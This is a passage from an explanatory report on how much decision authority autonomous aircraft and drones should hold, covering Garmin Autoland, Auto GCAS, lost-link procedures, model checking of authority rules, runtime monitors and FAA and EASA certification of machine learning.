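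The drone also needs a rule for short interruptions. If it started its lost-link procedure every time the link dropped for a second, it would keep leaving and rejoining its route. Waiting longer before starting the procedure avoids this but leaves less time to escape the storm. Once the link returns, the drone should report where it is and what it is doing before it accepts new orders, because the pilot's information may be several minutes old.

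### One remote pilot and twenty drones

Nagarajan and colleagues expect one remote pilot to look after many cargo drones. The chance of an unanswered request rises quickly with the number of drones. Suppose each drone needs a decision once an hour, at random, and each decision takes an average of two minutes. With five drones, the pilot is busy for 10 minutes in every hour, so a new request has about a 17 percent chance of arriving while the pilot is busy. With 20 drones, the chance is 67 percent.

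The wait grows faster than the number of drones. In the simplest standard queueing model, which lets decision times vary widely around the average, the average wait is 24 seconds with five drones and four minutes, ten times as long, with 20.

Real emergencies would be worse than this because one storm can affect every drone in a region, and one broken ground station can cut all their links at once. If every drone then follows the same fixed procedure, they may all arrive at C together. An operator should therefore check its lost-link procedures for the whole fleet as well as for each drone, and give the drones different alternates, altitudes or arrival times.

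Giving the aircraft more authority in advance shortens the queue for the remote pilot, but it also means the pilot makes fewer of the decisions. Frequent, easily reversed choices such as circling are the obvious ones to automate first. Operators could also limit the number of drones per pilot based on how many might need help in the same storm, rather than in an average hour.

### Garmin Autoland

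Garmin developed Emergency Autoland for aircraft with nobody able to fly them, and regulators first certified it in 2020. The Air Current, an aviation news site, reports that a 1999 Learjet accident directly inspired the system. The jet lost cabin pressure, and its pilots did not respond to controllers for nearly four hours. It then crashed in South Dakota, killing all six people on board, including the golfer Payne Stewart.

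Anyone on board can start the system with a button, and it can also start by itself. It first keeps the wings level or climbs to avoid terrain while it selects an airport. The choice depends on fixed features, such as runway dimensions, and on current wind and rain. The system then flies there, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. It cannot abandon a bad approach and try again.

Airliners that land automatically in thick fog have two or three copies of critical equipment. Garmin thought that meeting that standard in full would make Autoland too expensive for small aircraft. Phil Straub, who runs its aviation division, argued that a flight that loses its pilot has little chance of ending well anyway, though AIN's *NTSB* (2026) reports that a passenger safely landed a King Air C90A in 2024 after the pilot had a cardiac arrest. American and European regulators generally agreed with Garmin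 and relaxed some requirements. The flight manual for the King Air B200, a twin-engined turboprop, limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation.

Autoland's first use in a real emergency, on 20 December 2025, did not fit that description. A King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) quotes the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, as saying that both pilots immediately put on oxygen masks. The emergency descent system and Autoland then engaged automatically, and the aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

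The pilots could have taken back control but chose not to. The operator told FlightGlobal that the pilots were in cloud and ice over mountains, did not know why the pressure had failed, and were ready to take over. It also cited the system's "binary (all-or-nothing) function". The Air Current reports that someone on the emergency frequency that day said the crew could not change radio channels without cancelling Autoland. On the British PACT scale, they could not keep the landing at level 5 while taking the radio back to level 0.

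AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* reports the first official statements. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control, that the emergency system had activated, and that it was investigating. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) was still gathering information to decide whether to open an investigation. Garmin confirmed the activation and the successful landing. Neither the agencies nor Garmin explained the pilots' decision, so the only account of their reasons comes from their employer.

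The landing began as a form of management by exception. After a loss of pressure, the aircraft descends to 15,000 feet, and Autoland follows if the pilots do not intervene. Silence is normally weak evidence of consent, but these pilots in effect authorised the landing themselves, because they reportedly knew what the system was doing, could stop it and decided to let it continue. If both had been unconscious, the authority would have come from whoever put the aircraft into service with the automatic function enabled.

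A safety case for landing with unconscious pilots does not automatically cover flights where the pilots are conscious. Suppose, for illustration, that Autoland fails in one landing in 1,000. Using it is an excellent risk if the alternative is an almost certain crash. It is a poor risk if the two pilots would crash only once in 10,000 such flights, but a good one if the ice and the unexplained fault raise their risk to one in 100. Nobody has published figures that would show which case applied over Colorado.

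Autoland also handled predictability well. Its synthetic voice announced which runway it would use, and the controller closed the airport to other traffic for the landing. But the voice also said, falsely, that the pilot was incapacitated. An automatic message should report facts the system can detect, such as that it is flying the aircraft and has received no pilot input, without giving a cause.

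Garmin said at the time that 1,700 aircraft were flying with Autoland. Daleo (2026) reports in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* that ten months later there was still only one recorded activation outside tests. A system that failed half the time would have an even chance of succeeding on its first attempt, so most of the evidence for Autoland's reliability has to come from its test flights and analysis. The flight is even weaker evidence that Autoland can choose an airport well, because the crew had been heading to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan anyway, according to AvBrief.

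### Automatic ground collision avoidance

A fighter pilot who loses consciousness in a hard turn may have only seconds before hitting the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control in those seconds. Thuloweit explains in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the system continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. The instant the predicted path touches the mapped terrain, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity until the aircraft is clear.

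In May 2016 a trainee in an F-16 passed out during air combat practice over the American Southwest. His instructor saw the danger and called "recover" several times over the radio. The radio worked, but only the trainee could act on the order, and he was still unconscious. By the time he woke and pulled back on the stick, Auto GCAS had already started to roll the aircraft upright.

The designers ranked three priorities, which Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, list as follows:

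1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede the mission.
3. Avoid a collision with the ground.

The system's purpose, preventing collisions with the ground, comes last in its priorities. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes an open-source version, explains that a system that cannot reliably determine the aircraft's attitude might pull it into the ground, so it switches itself off instead. The second priority exists because pilots turn off systems that keep interrupting them, and then lose the protection.

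To find out when an automatic recovery would feel like an interruption, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up at the latest moment they found comfortable. Engineers used the results to work out a "nuisance budget", the time between when a recovery stops being annoying and the last moment it would still work. The system has to act within that time. By then an alert pilot would normally have acted, so the system rarely has to overrule anyone.

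Final authority was harder to settle. Testers at first let pilots override the recovery at any time. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, they changed their minds after finding that even a slight push in the wrong direction could send the aircraft below its safety floor. The version in service still has an override but starts a recovery without any action from the pilot, according to Defense One's sponsored article *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s Seven Years Ahead* (2020). Pilots can also switch the system off. The testers' experience suggests an override should require a deliberate action, because a dazed pilot may move the stick by accident.

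Automatic ground collision avoidance has a good record. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure. If service conditions matched the tests, a failure rate above about 1 in 550 would be unlikely. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. That count leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent, so it cannot give a success rate. The designers estimated from past accidents that the system could prevent 98 percent of such crashes.

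Lyons and colleagues also warn that pilots who trust the system too much may fly more aggressively. The head-up display has two arrows that move toward each other as a recovery approaches. Pilots said these helped them anticipate the system, but a pilot could also use them to judge how much closer to the ground to fly.

Auto GCAS can default to doing nothing in uncertain cases because a pilot is normally flying the aircraft. The cargo drone has no pilot to fall back on while its link is down, and if it does nothing it might fly into the storm. Its designers can copy Auto GCAS's narrow trigger and familiar manoeuvre, but they need a different default for uncertain cases.

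### How far the argument from reaction time goes

In 2011, the Ministry of Defence accepted automatic defences against incoming fire, again because humans would not have time to respond. Its examples were Phalanx and C-RAM, which were in use in Afghanistan. The Ministry argued that the damage C-RAM's automatic mode would prevent would justify any harm the mode was expected to cause nearby.

A person's lack of time to decide does not mean that a machine will decide well. C-RAM has an easier task than most weapons because a shell in flight is hard to mistake for a civilian. The Ministry thought that some autonomous operation was already possible against easily distinguished targets in uncluttered surroundings, but doubted that this would help much in crowded cities and coastal waters.

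The same argument applies to evading a missile. In late 2025 an experimental fighter, the X-62A, received a simulated warning of a surface-to-air missile, and its onboard AI turned the aircraft away without any action by the pilot. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) quotes a manager at the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, as saying that the aircraft responded in a tactically appropriate way. One test with a simulated missile is little evidence of how often the evasion would work. But waiting for approval could easily make evasion useless, and a turn endangers few people if the surrounding airspace is clear.

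Firing back at the launcher is different because the missile is already in the air, so destroying the launcher a few seconds sooner will usually not stop it. Firing sooner might still help if the launcher's radar is guiding the missile or a second shot is imminent. The aircraft would also have to find the right target. The Ministry warned that a remote pilot might not be able to tell where an attack came from, and that an automated aircraft might lack the intelligence to respond lawfully without human direction. Deciding whether to attack a launcher parked beside a block of flats is much harder than deciding how to respond to the missile.

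For each action, it helps to ask whether waiting for an answer would cause the harm that the action is meant to prevent. It would for dodging a missile or shooting it down, but usually not for attacking the missile's launcher.

Some emergencies also require a fast decision only because nobody made it in advance. A commander who sends an aircraft near a known missile battery may have hours beforehand to decide what the aircraft is allowed to do if the battery fires. The cargo drone's operator cannot approve each turn away from a helicopter, but can decide before take-off how sharply the drone may turn and whether it may cross the motorway to avoid a collision.

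## How can the ranking and the authority rules be checked before flight?

Suppose the cargo drone may turn away from a helicopter without asking the operator, but must ask before crossing the motorway. Before take-off, the operator needs evidence that the software will keep to that limit and that it ranks its options well. A single unauthorised turn would disprove the claim that the drone never acts without authority, and the operator could find it in the log, but couldn't tell from any log whether C should have ranked above B.

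Patchett, Jump and Fisher (2015) point out in *Safety and Certification of Unmanned Air Systems* that regulators do not certify a pilot's decisions as part of the aircraft. The usual safety analysis for crewed aircraft is therefore little help in checking software that takes over those decisions.

Test flights alone cannot show that an autonomous aircraft is safe enough. The standard for crewed aircraft allows a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours, and Patchett and colleagues expect the same principle to apply to large uncrewed ones. To show with 95 percent confidence that an aircraft meets this standard, engineers would need about three billion test hours without such a failure. A thousand drones flying day and night would take more than 340 years to complete them.

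### Checking every order of events

Dennis and colleagues used model checking, an exhaustive search, to check how an agent chose among unethical plans. The method suits authority rules even better, because the drone either has permission or it doesn't. Engineers model the drone as a set of states and the steps between them. If a rule fails in any state the drone can reach, the checking program prints the steps that led there.

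One rule for the cargo drone might be that whenever it begins a diversion to C, it holds an approval for that diversion that has neither expired nor been cancelled. In temporal logic, which describes how facts may change over time, the rule is

□(divert(C) → approved(C) ∧ ¬expired(C) ∧ ¬cancelled(C))

The square means "at every moment", the arrow "implies", ∧ "and", and ¬ "not". divert(C) is true at the moment the drone starts to turn.

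A program that checks for approval before every turn can still break this rule:

1. The remote pilot approves the diversion.
2. The drone checks the approval and finds it valid.
3. A cancellation arrives.
4. The drone starts to turn.

A simulation would reveal the fault only if a cancellation happened to arrive in the split second between the check and the turn. A model checker tries every order of events, so it finds the fault if the model includes cancellations. Programmers can then fix it by joining the check and the turn into one step that no message can interrupt.

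A drone that never diverts obeys the rule perfectly, so the operator also needs a rule that makes it ask:

□(best(C) ∧ ¬approved(C) → ◇request(C))

The diamond means "now or at some later moment", so a request sent after C has gone out of reach also satisfies this rule. An aircraft would need a rule with a deadline, such as a request within five seconds, which some model checkers can handle.

The main limit is the number of states, which can double with each yes-or-no fact added to the model. Ten facts give up to 1,024 states, and thirty give up to about a billion. Engineers therefore have to leave most of the world out of the model, and the proof covers only what they include.

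### A virtual aircraft and the Rules of the Air

*Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (Webster, Cameron and colleagues, 2014) applied the method to a virtual uncrewed aircraft. An agent called the Executive made the high-level decisions, such as when to taxi and when to avoid other traffic. It collected information from seven subsystems in turn, including the fuel sensors, the route planner and the air traffic control radio. Separate flight control software carried out its decisions. The model checker ran the Executive's actual program instead of a simplified copy, which removed one possible source of error.

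The model contained no pilot. The Executive took the place of the aircraft's commander, and Webster and colleagues assumed that a pilot set its goals and limits and could take control at any point. They did not model that takeover, or a pilot who approves, refuses or fails to answer, and left the pilot's part to future work. They argued that even a remotely piloted aircraft temporarily becomes fully autonomous when its link fails.

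The software had to satisfy 23 properties. Some came from the Rules of the Air. Most of the others came from interviews with experts about airmanship, the unwritten good sense expected of a competent pilot. For example, the Executive had to know its fuel level before it taxied, cruised or began an approach. If a notice closed airspace on its route, it had to request a new route and follow it.

The property closest to an authority rule concerns taxiing, which British rules forbid without permission from the airfield:

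□(B(exec, taxying) → B(exec, taxiClearanceGiven))

B(exec, …) means that the Executive believes something. Webster and colleagues wrote matching rules for lining up on the runway and taking off. All three rules have the same form as the diversion rule, so the technique should also work for a remote pilot's approvals. But they describe only what the Executive believes, so if it mistakes another aircraft's clearance for its own, it can taxi into traffic without breaking the taxi rule.

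The proof for head-on encounters also covers only part of the rule. The model checker confirmed only that when the Executive believes another aircraft is in the way, it eventually switches to emergency avoidance. The proof assumes that the route planner will then produce the required turn to the right. Three of the 23 properties use this same formula, each to represent a different rule.

Another rule forbids flying within 500 feet of another aircraft. The first model consisted of yes-or-no messages and contained no distances, so Webster and colleagues built a second model with positions, speeds and headings, in which another aircraft approached head-on. The two aircraft came no closer than 1,129 feet. In a detailed flight simulator, they came within 820 feet of each other in the same encounter.

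The model had overestimated the closest distance, at least partly because its aircraft changed heading instantly. When the team added the simulator's turn rate of 0.83 degrees per second, the model's closest distance fell to 929 feet, compared with 820 feet in the simulator. Both were well above 500 feet. The team then rechecked the rule for about a thousand sensor ranges from 16,700 to 20,000 feet, and it held for all of them.

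In another case, model checking caught an error that simulation had missed. The Executive stored a fuel reading at the start of the flight and never deleted it. After the next reading, it could hold two fuel levels at once and might have approved a route using the wrong one. The simulated flights never exposed the error because the virtual aircraft always carried enough fuel. The model checker found it in under six minutes. Adding one instruction fixed it, and the check that confirmed the fix ran for almost two hours.

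These two errors are a good reason to use both methods. More detail isn't always better, because a detailed model covers only the encounters that someone has set up. The 500-foot result, for example, applies only to one intruder approaching head-on at a constant height. A simple model can represent an approaching aircraft as a single yes-or-no signal and check both cases.

Webster and colleagues also assumed that the sensors were accurate, that the route planner was reliable and that the flight controls would carry out the Executive's commands. They further assumed that they had found the right requirements and translated them correctly into logic. The model checker would need a formal assessment before a regulator could accept its results. Most importantly, they did not test whether the planner's routes were good, so the work supports the claim about authority much more than the claim about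 ranking.

### Comparing the ranking with aircrew

A good choice can turn out badly. If the drone has an 80 percent chance of a clean flight, it will run into trouble one time in five even when continuing was the right decision. Nobody sees what would have happened on the other route. Experienced people also disagree about which choice is best. In the Georgia Tech fire scenario, seven of eight pilots disagreed with the expert's first choice.

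Engineers can test for some plainly wrong rankings even without an agreed correct one. An option that is at least as good as another in every respect should never rank below it. If the only change is a stronger storm on the way to a destination, that destination should not move up the list. A computer can run such checks on millions of invented situations. These checks catch faulty calculations, but a ranking with badly chosen weights can pass them all.

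In 2007, Patchett and Sastry planned an assessment that would end by comparing the system with aircrew in the same situations. They would first study published incidents and accidents, work out suitable responses, and interview crews to add to them. They would then modify the system to deal with typical incidents and estimate how it should respond to some of them.

Writing down the expected response beforehand is a good idea, because a surprise shows that the engineers do not fully understand their system. However, the team would be testing the system on incidents it had already adapted the system to handle, so it would be better to keep some incidents back until the final test. Published reports also favour events that went badly, so the set should include ordinary flights on which a crew diverted without difficulty.

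The system's agreement with pilots also means little unless researchers measure how often pilots agree among themselves. Suppose ten pilots face the same storm, and six divert to C while four continue to B. A system that picks C agrees with only 60 percent of them, but no other choice would match more of them. Two of the ten pilots picked at random would agree only 47 percent of the time. A separate panel could then judge the disputed choices without knowing which came from the machine.

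It is unclear whether the team ever made this comparison. In the abstract of his 2013 thesis, Patchett reports implementing the architecture, analysing accidents, and working through scenarios involving collision avoidance, failures of mission management, take-off and landing, and lost communications. He does not mention a trial against aircrew there. Scenario analysis can show how a design ought to behave, but it is weaker evidence than a test comparing the design's choices with those of pilots, who might choose better.

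By 2015 Patchett, with Jump and Fisher, was proposing a different order of work, in which engineers would first verify the decision software against its logical specification. They would then test it in many randomly varied situations using simple aircraft models, and repeat the difficult cases in more realistic simulators. Patchett and colleagues thought simulated evidence alone was unlikely ever to be enough to certify an aircraft, but engineers would use it to direct flight tests towards the situations where the software struggles.

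They also noted that autonomous aircraft have an advantage over crewed ones, because engineers can test the same decision software that will fly, while a test pilot may not make the same decisions as the airline pilot who later flies the aircraft.

### Changing the inputs

A sensitivity test changes the uncertain inputs to see whether the ranking reverses, as it did between the two airports. Changing one input at a time can miss a reversal. The cargo drone's scores of 60 for C and 50 for B were based on a 0.8 chance of a clean flight, worth 100, and a value of −150 for a damaged drone. Suppose the true chance could be from 0.77 to 0.83, and the value of a damaged drone from −110 to −190.

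| What changes | Best score for B | Top option |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | C |
| Chance of a clean flight only | 57.5 | C |
| Value of the damage only | 58 | C |
| Both | 64.3 | B |

C still ranks first when either input changes alone, but B ranks first when both change in B's favour. With dozens of inputs, a computer would have to sample many combinations.

The test should also record how many points a wrong choice would lose. In the case most favourable to B, choosing C loses 4.3 points. In the least favourable case, B scores 33.3, so choosing it would lose 26.7 points. C is therefore a reasonable choice even though it does not always rank first.

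The operator can use the results to help set the authority rules. There is a better case for authorising an action in advance if the top option rarely changes in that kind of situation and a mistake would have minor consequences. If small errors often reverse the ranking and a mistake would have serious consequences, the remote pilot should decide, provided they have better information than the drone. But the test can vary only the inputs in the score, so it cannot reveal a missing one.

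### A simple monitor over a complex planner

Runtime assurance limits a planner that engineers cannot fully verify. A simple monitor checks each proposed action against a short list of rules, like the governance layer in Merryweather's design. If an action breaks a rule, the monitor blocks it and switches to a fallback that engineers have already verified.

This can make the authority rule much easier to prove. The engineers let the modelled planner propose anything at any time, instead of modelling how it works, and the model checker searches for an unauthorised command that gets past the monitor. The result then covers even a badly faulty planner, as long as every command to the controls has to go through the monitor.

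| Planner's choice | Monitor's response | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the closed motorway to B | Blocks it and circles | Keeps the drone away from the helicopters |
| Divert to C without approval | Blocks it, circles and asks | Leaves the decision with the remote pilot |
| Return to A when C is approved and better | Allows it | The delivery fails for no good reason |

The monitor cannot stop a poor choice that breaks no rule, such as returning to A in the last row. To detect that C was better, it would need the weather, the value of the cargo and a way to score the options. This would make it about as complex as the planner, and as hard to verify.

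The monitor must also act while its fallback still works. In the earlier fuel example, a drone flying directly away from C had 15 minutes before a diversion would cut into its reserve. If the fallback is to land at C, blocking a bad plan after 20 minutes is too late to keep that reserve intact.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) is the final report of an American project that ran from 2021 to 2024. It assesses runtime assurance as one way to reduce the risk from learned functions, and recommends new standards and certification processes for AI and more research on real-time monitoring. Runtime assurance is a promising part of a safety case, but regulators do not yet have a settled way to approve the functions it monitors.

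### What regulators will approve

If programmers write the ranking code by hand, as NASA's team did, they can trace each line to a requirement and use the existing software standards. Since 2011 these standards have included a supplement on formal methods such as model checking.

A neural network, which learns its behaviour from examples, does not fit these standards well. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) gives the example of test coverage, the share of a program that its tests exercise. Every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100 percent coverage while showing almost nothing about how the network will handle the next input.

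Slides by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2024) distinguish learned systems, whose algorithms are fixed, from learning systems, which can keep changing during operation. Engineers can test the version of a learned system that will fly, but a learning system may behave differently after it is approved. The FAA's first approvals will therefore concentrate on learned systems.

Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, a function close to ranking courses of action, and the FAA agreed on the evidence the company would need to certify it. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that Collins deliberately chose a function with little effect on safety, because the pilot always decides. The agreement shows that a regulator can accept advice from a neural network, but it sets no precedent for a network that diverts an aircraft on its own.

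The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began with general guidance instead of individual projects. At first it will accept only systems that learn from labelled examples before they enter service, and it excludes learned components from the two highest assurance levels, A and B. Level A covers software whose failure could be catastrophic. A function that can send a two-tonne drone to the wrong place might well need level A or B, so a learned version could probably be approved to advise the remote pilot sooner than to act alone.

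EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* describes plans for a second proposal in 2026 to build those specifications into the rules for each area of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published draft guidance on advanced automation, where the human may be remote or absent. The draft, which was open for comment until 12 August, covers reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a reward, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge.

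mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog summary of the draft, says that EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of such systems. The agency instead wants developers to define the conditions the system can handle and manage the uncertainty that remains. In some cases, an independent oversight system could take the place of the person watching.

Human approval will not make up for weak evidence. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warned that putting a human in the loop is not enough, and suggested asking whether the person's role is realistic in abnormal conditions. The role may not be realistic for a remote pilot who receives four diversion requests at once.

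The two regulators also disagree about emphasis. An international committee has been writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first version in mid-2026, limited to assurance levels C and D. The FAA was concerned that the draft focused on how developers build a model rather than on how the finished model performs. It wants evidence such as the model's expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. For a ranking, developers should measure that sensitivity in the scores as well as in the order, because a tiny change in the input can correctly reverse two nearly tied options.

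Research on reinforcement learning is at an earlier stage. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts an existing method for building a safety argument, in which developers link each claim about a system to evidence. Its worked example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding. Stopping is usually a safe fallback for such a vehicle, but not for an aircraft. The reward used in training can also leave out a harm, as a hand-written score can.
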